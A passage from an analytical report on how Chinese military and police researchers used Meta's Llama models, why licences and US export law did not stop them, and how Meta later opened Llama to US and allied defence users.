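| ChatGLM | Tsinghua, Zhipu | March 2023 | 6 | Little; its basic design is older than Llama |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | June 2023 | 7, 13 | Much of the architecture |
| Qwen | Alibaba | August 2023 | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Architecture, with changes |
| Yi | 01.AI | November 2023 | 6, 34 | Architecture |
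| DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | November 2023 | 7, 67 | Most of the architecture |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 8, 70 | Architecture and weights |

Llama's architecture combined improvements that other researchers had already published, and one of the most important came from China. In 2021 Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, proposed a new way for a model to keep track of word order. The method rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that grows with its position. A token at position m turns by mθ and one at position n by nθ, so when the model compares the two, the result depends on the distance between them, m − n. Meta used this method in Llama, and Chinese developers then adopted it along with the rest of Llama's architecture.

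Much of what Chinese developers copied was in Meta's paper, so they could have copied it even if Meta had never released a model. Releasing the weights also helped, because it let anyone confirm that the design worked as well as Meta claimed and gave thousands of programmers a reason to write free tools for it. Nobody has measured how much time this saved Chinese companies.

Unlike the others in the table, the two models in the last row contain Meta's weights. When DeepSeek released R1, it also offered six smaller models for people who couldn't run the full version, which has 671 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Four were built on Qwen and two on Llama. The largest of the six, with 70 billion parameters, was built on Llama 3.3.

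A buyer can easily miss this, because people often shorten the name to "DeepSeek 70B". In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had approved "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans to its doctors. The only 70B version of R1 that DeepSeek released is built on Llama. If the hospital named its model correctly, a PLA institution had adopted Meta's weights under a Chinese name, just when the purchasing records seem to show Llama disappearing. Some of the 150 references that Haver counted could also be to Llama-based models, though the larger Qwen versions and the full R1 were just as easy to download.

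### What the teams would have used without Llama

If Meta had kept its weights private, the teams would have had to use other open-weight models, and their options would have depended on when they started. LLaMA came out on 24 February 2023. ChatGLM-6B followed less than three weeks later, and BLOOM, whose training text included a good deal of Chinese, had been available since July 2022. Both would have worked for a chatbot like ChatBIT, although ChatGLM-6B was less than half the size of LLaMA-13B. The first strong Chinese model of equal size was Baichuan-13B, released in July 2023, about four and a half months after LLaMA. In Baichuan's tests, it was far better than LLaMA-13B in Chinese and somewhat better in English.

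NORINCO's researchers would at first have had more trouble finding a Chinese substitute, because they were using a 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 70B appeared on 18 July 2023, and China had no open-weight equivalent until DeepSeek and Alibaba each released one at the end of November, again a gap of about four and a half months. Alibaba reported a score of 77.4 for Qwen-72B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, and Meta reported 68.9 for Llama 2 70B. NORINCO's paper came out nine months after Qwen-72B, so by then the researchers could have used a better Chinese model if they had wanted to start again.

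AVIC's team probably cared less about a model's Chinese, since its model had to adjust a simulation, not write for officers. It could have tried Qwen-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2023, or Mistral 7B, a French model released that September. The police would have lost the least without Llama, because their work was almost entirely reading and writing Chinese.

Llama's direct contribution to the published cases looks small, and sometimes negative, compared with the best alternative. At most, Llama could have given a team that needed a model of a particular size a head start of four or five months, and there is no sign in the papers that any team made much use of it. This estimate covers only public work, and a secret project that began in the spring of 2023 could have gained more.

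It also assumes that the Chinese models would have appeared on the same dates without Llama, which is harder to defend for Baichuan, Yi and DeepSeek than for ChatGLM. Tsinghua had released the weights of a 130-billion-parameter model in August 2022, six months before LLaMA, so Chinese researchers already had the skill to build large models and some willingness to share them. But if Meta had published neither the weights nor the paper, the companies behind Baichuan, Yi and DeepSeek would have had to work out more of the design themselves, perhaps from earlier papers by Google and others, which might have delayed their models. They might also have felt less pressure to give those models away.

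### Cheung's reading and Hannas's

Cheung concluded in the Jamestown Foundation's report that China was using American technology to modernise its armed forces, with direct consequences for the United States and its allies. The evidence supports part of this. Researchers at several military and defence institutions did choose Llama, sometimes when they had Chinese alternatives, so they must have seen some advantage in it. That advantage may have been familiarity, since Llama had the most guides, tools and published experiments. But Cheung inferred a military benefit from the model's use, and the public record contains a simulation, a conference paper, police studies and patent applications. Nobody has publicly identified a system in service that worked better because of Llama, which a benefit to the PLA in the field would require.

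Pomfret and Pang quoted William Hannas, the lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as seeing no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", because its best scientists work too closely with America's best. In 2023 the center found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. ChatGLM and the Chinese work behind Llama's design fit Hannas's view well. The PLA hospital fits it less well because, if the report is right, its doctors are using model weights that Meta paid to train.

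Hannas was talking about China's access to AI in general, and Cheung about what particular researchers did with Llama, so they could both be right. Hannas's argument suggests that it would have been hard to extend a delay of a few months by withholding one company's weights, since Chinese researchers would still have read the same papers and worked with the same American colleagues. It doesn't settle whether a delay of a few months is worth having.

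## Why the licence and export law did not stop it

Meta first tried to control LLaMA by choosing who could have it. From Llama 2 onwards, it let nearly everyone have the weights but restricted what they could do with them. The US government also had export law, which it was already using to keep advanced chips from China.

### The leak of March 2023

Meta sent a download link for LLaMA to each researcher it approved. Besides commercial use, the licence ruled out military purposes and surveillance.

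About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the models on 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server for the file's owner to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, all four models came to about 235 gigabytes, which would take roughly an hour to download on a very fast home connection.

Vetting applicants fails as soon as one of them passes the file on. Suppose each approved person leaks it with probability q, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is

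1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent with 1,000 recipients and more than 99 percent with 5,000. To keep that chance below 1 percent with 1,000 recipients, Meta would have needed a group in which only about one person in 100,000 would leak.

Since ChatBIT's makers used LLaMA-13B, they probably worked from a leaked copy, though one of the university authors could have applied to Meta for access. Nobody has reported which. An applicant would have accepted the licence and broken it by building a military tool. Someone who downloaded the model over BitTorrent may never have agreed to the licence, so Meta would have to rely on copyright. It is uncertain whether American copyright protects model weights, because it covers works by human authors and an algorithm sets the weights.

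Either way, ChatBIT is a poor example of the harm from deliberate open release, and the aircraft and arms makers' work with Llama 2 is a better one.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, and their letter does not mention China or any army.

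The senators argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, because so little protected it. They also complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crime. LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, a request ChatGPT refused. This is weak evidence of added danger, because a fraudster can write such a note without help. The senators' argument about the leak was stronger, since a leak was close to inevitable if Meta approved thousands of people.

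They asked nine questions and wanted answers within nine days. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had checked them, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They also acknowledged that open models help outside researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI.

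VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to "an open science-based approach". It also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to the public, no longer trying to choose its users, so a leak of that kind could not happen again.

### What the later licences forbid

To download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, a user gives Meta contact information and accepts the licence. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, the licence makes Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement, so a user who violates the policy also breaches the contract.

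Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which it lists among activities that risk death or bodily harm. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3 and Llama 4, but later made an exception for US defence users. The radar-jamming study and NORINCO's simulated forces plainly fall under the ban.

It is less clear whether the police work in Yueqing broke the policy. The policy forbids processing sensitive personal information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws", but Chinese law gives the police wide powers to collect such information, so a system for searching residents' social media posts might comply. The Llama 2 policy also omits the explicit ban on surveillance that was in the first LLaMA licence.

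Other clauses deal with competitors. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Fortune (2023) noted that this was at odds with Meta's generous tone at the launch. The limit applies only to user numbers in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out, so a company that grows past it later can keep using the model. The limit covered Tencent, whose messaging service WeChat has more than a billion users, but not a PLA institute, which has no app users.

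The Llama 2 licence also banned using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, which would have forbidden rivals from distilling Llama. By Llama 3.2, Meta had dropped this clause and instead required anyone who distributed a model improved with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek put it at the end in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. This breach is visible in the name, but there is no public sign that Meta objected. A PLA hospital reportedly approved the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

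### What a breach lets Meta do

If a user breaks the Llama 2 licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete and stop using the model. Meta can sue in California for breach of contract, and perhaps for copyright infringement, since someone without a valid licence has no permission to copy the files.

These powers work fairly well against an American company. It has money and a reputation to lose, and its lawyers would probably tell it to comply before a case reached court. Against the PLA, Meta would have trouble at every stage:

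1. It has to learn of the breach. For that it depends on published papers, patents and journalists.
2. It has to identify the user. Someone at a military institute can give a false name, or copy the files from a colleague.
3. It has to get the case heard. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is a commercial act, whatever the software is for.
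4. It has to prove a loss, which is difficult for a product it gives away.
5. It has to enforce the judgment. American law protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to delete anything.

Even if the PLA obeyed a court order to delete its copies of Llama, Meta could not confirm that it had, because Meta would have no way to detect hidden copies.

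When third parties copy Meta's models, the licence accompanies the copies only as a label. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted version of Meta's October 2026 model, carries the name of Meta's licence. Users can see from the label which rules apply, but software that runs the weights doesn't check whether they work for an army.

The licence restrains people who want to obey it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers, government agencies and others who are unsure whether their plans are allowed. A defence contractor in an allied country might well ask before going ahead. The ban on military use therefore restricts friendly armed forces more than hostile ones.

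### What an API provider can do instead

Offering Llama through an API, as the senators suggested, would have given Meta more control. An API provider can require identification and refuse customers from certain countries. OpenAI, which does not offer its API in China, began blocking more traffic from there in July 2024. If ChatBIT's makers had used a commercial fine-tuning service, they would have had to upload their 100,000 military dialogues to an American company's computers, and the finished model would have stayed there.

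A provider can also cut a customer off without going to court. Chinese users can still get around such controls by hiding their location or buying access through a company abroad. The distillation campaigns of 2026 show how much they can collect before anyone stops them.

For much military work, though, even an API with no checks would be a poor substitute for a download. An intelligence unit that sends its questions to an American server reveals its interests to the company running it, and an aircraft's jamming system can't depend on an internet connection. The commanders' assistant that Cui's team built also had to work on a closed network.

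### Why export law does not reach published weights

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, emailing a controlled chip design to Beijing is an export, as is shipping the chip. But the regulations exclude most technology and software that is "published", which means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website usually counts as publishing it.

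This exclusion lets scientists publish papers and speak at conferences without asking permission. It also means the government does not have to try to stop one country from reading what everyone else can read.

In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, a list of organisations subject to special export restrictions. An American company therefore needs a licence to sell the university even an ordinary processor. But if Llama 2 counts as published, the university could download the 7-billion-parameter version without anyone breaking export law. The university named that version in its patent application on satellite imagery. The special rules for exports to military users wouldn't prevent the download either, because they mostly apply to items that the regulations already cover.

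The law does restrict some direct help. Without a licence, Americans may not knowingly support Chinese military intelligence organisations, even with technology that is otherwise uncontrolled. An engineer whom AMS hired to fine-tune Llama could be breaking that rule. Putting a model online for everyone is different because Meta doesn't know who will download it.

The original LLaMA's status is less clear because Meta gave it only to approved applicants and did not publish it in the ordinary sense. That probably made little difference, since the regulations had no category for model weights in 2023. LLaMA would most likely have counted as low-sensitivity technology, which can go to most recipients without a licence. Even if a licence had been required, the person who posted the link on 4chan was unlikely to apply for one.

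Llama's licences ban military use and require users to obey trade laws, but the trade-law requirement adds little because export law exempts the published model.

### The short-lived rule on model weights

On 15 January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the first US export control specifically for model weights, as part of a larger system for controlling AI chips. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and the government would normally have refused one for China.

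Training a model like Llama takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so total training operations are roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The table gives the results for three of Meta's models.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Operations (C) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.08% |
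| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

LLaMA-13B was about 1,300 times too small for the rule to cover, even if it had been a closed model. The rule also exempted open-weight models of any size, so it would not have covered any of the three. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing such models outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because restricting them would achieve little when China could download a stronger model. If Meta had released a stronger Llama, its competitors could have exported more of their own closed models without a licence.

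Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. It argued that the rule was too bureaucratic and would hold back American innovation.

No replacement aimed at model weights seems to have taken effect by late 2026, and the exclusion for published technology remains. In October 2026 Meta put the weights of Muse Spark Open online for download. That model might have stayed below the old threshold too. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so by the same formula it would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, some 25 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. (The formula leaves out some of the later training, which can be substantial.)

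The government could write a stricter rule, and it has made exceptions to the exclusion before. For years it required people who published encryption source code to email officials the web address. A bill introduced in the House in May 2024, the ENFORCE Act, would have made it easier to control exports of AI systems, but Congress did not pass it. A licensing rule for open weights would work only before release and would not affect Chinese models. It would also face a First Amendment challenge, since American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech.

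Chip controls would not have stopped ChatBIT either. They can slow a country that wants to train a frontier model on tens of thousands of processors, but the comparable Vicuna project fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on eight processors in a day.

### Whom the clauses protect

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that the licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing, and gives neither a revenue threshold nor a list of forbidden uses. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over a 12-month period. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay no fee,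 but must label their products "Built with Muse Spark Open". According to Riley, the licence still forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure.

The Llama 2 clause, which set a limit of 700 million users, mainly affected the owners of huge apps that compete with Meta for people's time. The revenue clause, which sets a limit of $20 million, is aimed at companies that host models for others and so compete with the API that Meta began selling in 2026. The revenue clause doesn't affect a defence ministry that runs the model on its own computers, because the ministry sells nothing.

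| Clause | Where it appears | Whom it restrains | Can Meta detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | The largest technology companies | Usually, since they publish user numbers |
| No improving other language models | Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 | Rival developers | Sometimes |
| "Built with" label | Llama 3 onwards, Muse Spark Open | Companies selling products | Usually, by looking at the product |
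| Separate agreement for larger hosts | Muse Spark Open | Cloud companies | Usually, since hosts advertise |
| No military use | Llama 2 to Llama 4, Muse Spark Open | Armed forces and arms makers | Rarely |

The first four clauses protect Meta's business, and most are fairly easy to enforce because a company that breaks them has to find customers in public. The military ban is meant to protect other people, and it is the hardest to enforce. Any developer that gives away weights would have the same difficulty, so this doesn't prove that Meta cares less about misuse. The ban is also useful to Meta, which can call a military project unauthorised when one comes to light.

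Meta's release of Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, without a military ban, is more revealing. According to NVIDIA's guide, *Muse Glimmer*, the model can run without an internet connection, as a closed military network requires. It is also more than twice the size of ChatBIT's base model. If Meta had expected a ban to keep military users away, Glimmer was an obvious place for one. Meta may have judged that a small model posed little danger, or that developers would prefer a standard licence they already knew. Either way, it was willing to give up the ban on a model it had little commercial reason to restrict.

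## How Meta responded and opened Llama to the US military

In response to the reports about ChatBIT in November 2024, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said the PLA had no permission to use Llama. Joelle Pineau, the vice-president of AI research, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with so little data. Meta also called the matter irrelevant in an unattributed statement. Three days after the Reuters report, the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for military work.

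### "Unauthorized"

Montgomery told Pomfret and Pang by phone that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized" and broke the acceptable use policy. The use was almost certainly unauthorized, but Montgomery cited the wrong document. Meta introduced the acceptable use policy with Llama 2. It had released LLaMA-13B under an earlier research licence, which also banned military use.

Meta's answer addressed whether the use was permitted, but its critics were objecting to the access itself. Meta also told Reuters that it took measures to prevent misuse. Nover, in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, restated this as a claim that Meta had taken unspecified action against ChatBIT's developers. The Reuters story contains no such claim, and it is hard to see what action Meta could have taken, since the developers had no account it could close.

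### Pineau's drop in the ocean

Pineau compared ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records with the trillions of tokens used to train most large models. These units differ because each record is an exchange containing many tokens. If records averaged 300 tokens, a number chosen only for illustration, the dataset would have held 30 million tokens, still only 0.003 percent of the trillion on which Meta trained LLaMA-13B.

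That percentage is a poor way to judge ChatBIT. The model had already learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason from the trillion tokens, and fine-tuning only has to adjust how it uses them, so developers normally do it with small datasets. Meta's engineers used 27,540 written examples for the first stage of turning Llama 2 into a chatbot, and found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. A later stage used more than a million human judgements about which of two answers was better. In May 2023 researchers from Meta and several universities made a capable chatbot from the largest LLaMA with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, far fewer than ChatBIT's developers used.

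Pineau's doubt about what the team had achieved is more reasonable than the comparison behind it. The researchers who used 1,000 examples concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering. If they were right, the 100,000 dialogues may have taught ChatBIT to sound like a military analyst without teaching it much about military affairs. To add a lot of knowledge, developers usually train on far more text, often billions of tokens. The small dataset is therefore a reason to doubt ChatBIT's expertise, but not to think that fine-tuning had little effect.

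### "Irrelevant"

*Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), published in Fortune's newsletter, gives the fullest version of Meta's statement and attributes it only to the company. Meta dismissed the "alleged role" of a "single, and outdated" version of Llama as "irrelevant" to the worldwide AI race, arguing that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States technologically and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies.

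Meta was fair to say "outdated", since LLaMA-13B was more than a year and a half old. It was wrong to say "single", because the Reuters story it was answering also described aircraft researchers using Llama 2. It also didn't need to say "alleged", because ChatBIT's developers had named the model in their own abstract.

The trillion-dollar figure is hard to check because Meta gave no source for it, and the published versions of the statement differ. In the version Nover quoted, China was spending the money to surpass the United States "on AI". China can't currently be spending that much on AI, because it spent about $470 billion on research and development in all fields in 2023. A trillion dollars over several years on technology in general is believable. Meta may have been thinking of a widely reported 2020 estimate that China would spend $1.4 trillion on digital infrastructure by 2025.

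Even if the figure were correct, it would not show that Llama was irrelevant. However much China spent on chips and data centres, a small team in Beijing could still have lacked a good alternative to LLaMA-13B when it started work. Meta's point about Chinese open models is much stronger, because it concerns what the researchers could have used instead. In most of the published cases, a Chinese model would have done as well or better, and Llama offered a head start of four or five months at most.

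### What Clegg announced

On 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to companies supporting these agencies. He did not list the agencies and named only one department, the State Department, for work on issues such as safe water and reliable electricity. He named 14 companies, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin and two newer defence firms, Palantir and Anduril, and described what some of them were doing with Llama.

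| Company | Use of Llama |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Combining aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster |
| Scale AI | Planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities |
| Lockheed Martin | Writing code, analysing data and improving business processes |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Hosting Llama on secure cloud services for sensitive data |
| IBM | Supplying Llama to national security agencies in data centres they manage themselves |

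Clegg also suggested that language models could help with logistics, tracing terrorist financing and cyber defence. Most of these are office tasks, but planning operations and looking for an enemy's weak points are military ones, and are close to the uses ChatBIT's makers intended.

Meta kept its ban on military use but made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. A spokesperson confirmed that the exception also covered Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. NDTV reported that Israel was not included, and that Meta would have no say in how the agencies used the model. Clegg wrote that Meta supported "responsible and ethical uses", but the company let governments decide what those were.

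In the rest of the post, Clegg argued that American open models are a strategic asset. He predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part, and that countries would then build that standard into their factories, banks and online shops. He said China was investing heavily to set the standard first, so it was in the interest of America and other democracies for American models to win. Meyer counted 13 uses of "open source" in the post and read it as an attempt to make Meta's version of openness look like the correct one.

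Clegg's prediction may be right, but he didn't explain how it would make the United States more secure. A company or army that builds on Llama adopts Meta's design and file formats, but it can fine-tune away whatever values Meta trained into the model. ChatBIT was itself a foreign project built on an American open model. The benefit to Meta is clearer, because outside improvements to a widely used Llama also help Meta's own products. Zuckerberg had told investors this five days earlier, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024).

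### Whether the decision came before the Reuters report

The timing made Clegg's post look like damage control, but the evidence suggests that Meta had decided earlier:

- In a submission to the US government in March 2024, Meta (2024) said that federal departments and agencies were building tools on Llama 2. It mentioned efficiency and public services, not defence.
- On 30 October 2024, two days before the Reuters report, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working with the public sector to get Llama adopted across the US government. He didn't mention defence either.
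- On 4 November Scale AI unveiled Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned over the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Military and security officials were already trying it out on classified networks.

Defense Llama is the best evidence that Meta was preparing the exception before it announced it. Meta had released Llama 3 in April, so Scale had probably spent about six months on its version, and getting new software onto classified networks takes longer than a weekend. Meyer also doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Unless Scale was breaking the acceptable use policy, Meta must have given it permission privately before announcing the exception.

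The Reuters report could still have affected when Meta made its announcement and how Clegg worded it. Meta knew about the story before it came out because Reuters had asked it for comment. In an account published in Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of Meta said that its executives already feared harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had made those fears worse, so a post about patriotic uses of Llama was an obvious response.

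### How good Defense Llama was

According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* page, the company trained the model on a large dataset that included military doctrine and international humanitarian law. Scale also taught it to write in the style of the US intelligence agencies. In one of Scale's examples, a planner preparing to defend an American base asks how an adversary might attack it.

Weapons experts criticized an advertisement in which Defense Llama advised on bombs for destroying a concrete building. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, told The Intercept (2024) that the answer got a warhead's designation wrong and referred to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States doesn't have. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, called the advertised output "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale replied that the image in the advertisement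 wasn't meant to represent what the model could do.

One advertisement is a poor test of a model. ChatBIT's developers had also chosen their own sample answers, so outsiders' evidence that Llama helped American officers was little better than their evidence that it helped Chinese ones.

### Allies, federal purchasing and Anduril

In September 2025, Meta widened the exception to include France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Clegg's successor, Kaplan (2025), announced the change in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* and wrote that Meta might add more countries in consultation with the US government. He also described a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which was testing whether AI and virtual reality could speed up routine repairs.

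In the same month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, announced an arrangement to make Llama easier for every department to use. Because the model was already free, there was no price to negotiate. GSA (2025) said its staff had instead checked that Llama met federal requirements, so that each agency would not have to repeat the work.

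Meta could earn money from defence in other ways. In June 2025 it bought 49 percent of Scale AI in a $14 billion deal and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported that by September Scale had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million. Meta gave Llama away, but it owned almost half of a contractor that adapted the model for the armed forces. However, Meta mainly wanted Scale for other reasons, and $100 million is very small compared with the $14 billion it paid.

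Meta's work with Anduril is mostly on hardware. Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders, had founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and sold it to Facebook in 2014. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets for soldiers. Kaplan called the programme the largest effort of its kind to improve soldiers' perception and decision-making. He also listed Anduril among the companies bringing Llama to allied governments.

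These exceptions covered Llama, but the licence for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, again forbade military use. An American contractor that wanted to switch to the newer model would presumably need Meta's permission. Zuckerberg returned to Clegg's strategic argument in his August 2026 essay, according to Fortune.

### Useful to one army, irrelevant to another

Within a few days, Meta had said that the Chinese military's use of Llama was irrelevant and that the American military's use of it was good for national security. Meyer observed that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

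Meta's dismissal of ChatBIT only partly conflicts with its offer of Llama to the US military, because Meta called ChatBIT's base model irrelevant to the global competition on AI but did not say that Llama was useless to an army. The Chinese researchers and the American agencies were also using different models. LLaMA-13B scored about 46 percent on MMLU, a set of English exam questions, while Meta reported 82 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Meta's partners also gave American agencies help that included cloud services cleared for secret data and engineers who could connect the model to existing systems.

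None of this would have kept the PLA behind for long. It could download Llama 3 on the day of its release, and Chinese companies such as DataExa and TRS do for the PLA roughly what Scale does for the Pentagon. Kaplan wrote that Llama suits defence because governments can run it without sending sensitive data to an AI company, fine-tune it on their own secret material and use it on devices in the field, all of which the PLA can do too.

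A better reconciliation depends on what each side would have used without Llama. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week unaided and 13 with Llama. If a Chinese analyst could write 14 with a Chinese model, Llama is useful but its release doesn't increase that analyst's output. An American analyst who can't put a Chinese model on a classified network, and has no other model available there, gains three reports a week from Llama. Meta can therefore say without contradiction that Llama matters more to American defence than to Chinese defence.

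But American agencies also had alternatives. Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, and three days after Clegg's post, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to defence agencies. Clegg did not try to show that Llama could do anything these models couldn't. If Meta judges Llama's value to China by what it added to the alternatives, it should judge Llama's value to the United States the same way, and that benefit may be modest too.

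### Congress and the Pentagon

The House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party said on X that it had noted the Reuters story. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models.

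McCaul was using the story to support a bill introduced six months earlier. The better argument for the bill is that it might have stopped the release of later, stronger American models, since it could not have recalled the Llama models that Chinese researchers already had.

The Pentagon responded more calmly. Its spokesman, John Supple, told Pomfret and Pang that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would keep monitoring its competitors' capabilities. The Pentagon had its own reasons not to condemn open release, since American officials were already trying Defense Llama.

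### Wynn-Williams's testimony

On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, made a much broader accusation. She told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook had secretly helped the Chinese government with technology in the hope of entering its market, and that Llama had since helped China too. Wynn-Williams had worked for the company from 2011 until it fired her in 2017, and had become its director of global public policy. She had just published a memoir, *Careless People*. Josh Hawley chaired the hearing and Richard Blumenthal took part. Both senators had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak in 2023, in a letter that did not mention China.

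Wynn-Williams's evidence is strongest on what Facebook did while she worked there. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records her testimony under oath that Facebook began briefing Chinese officials in 2015 on subjects including AI, facial recognition and data centres. She offered the senators internal documents in which the company described what it could do for China, such as helping it rely less on Cisco and IBM. But the documents Hawley displayed were about censorship, user data, a dissident's account and advertising. When he asked whether the AI briefings were regular, she suggested that the committee investigate. Some of the help she described was also public, since the Open Compute Project publishes its data-centre designs for anyone to use.

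Wynn-Williams then drew what she called a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama. She gave no evidence for the steps in between. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design behind Llama, in June 2017, about two years after the briefings began. ChatBIT's makers needed a copy of the weights and some knowledge of fine-tuning, both widely available by 2023. Wynn-Williams had left the company more than five years before the first LLaMA came out, so she had no inside knowledge of these later events. She also told the senators that Chinese researchers had used Llama for "AI weapons", but the published work consists of projects such as an intelligence chatbot and a radar-jamming simulation.

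Her claims about DeepSeek were weaker still. At the hearing she said it had been "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was partly based on Llama. She went further in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), where she wrote that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both built on Llama and "would not be possible" without it. Her footnote cites an Amazon guide to running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". DeepSeek made those small models by training Llama on R1's answers, so they are not evidence that R1 itself was built on Llama.

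Wynn-Williams also wrote that the Chinese models need about a tenth of the computing power it takes to run Llama. That ratio fits the computing power used to train the models, rather than to run them. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours to train V3, the model underlying R1, and Meta reported 30.8 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek used those hours to train a 671-billion-parameter model from scratch, which it would have had no reason to do if it were adapting Llama's weights. Chinese developers did borrow from Llama's architecture in 2023, so a more careful version of her claim would be true.

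Wynn-Williams also suggested a motive. She told Hawley that a strong Chinese open model lets Meta argue that America must win and that Meta is the American open option. Her account fits what Clegg wrote in 2024 and Zuckerberg in 2026, but that is not evidence that Meta helped create the threat. Chinese models also took many of Llama's users, which was against Meta's interest.

Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025). He said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for more than a decade and that Meta does not operate its services there today. Neither point rebuts the claim about AI briefings between 2015 and 2017. Meta could also have the $18 billion business in China that Wynn-Williams described without operating its services there, because that figure matches what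 Chinese companies pay Meta to advertise to people abroad.

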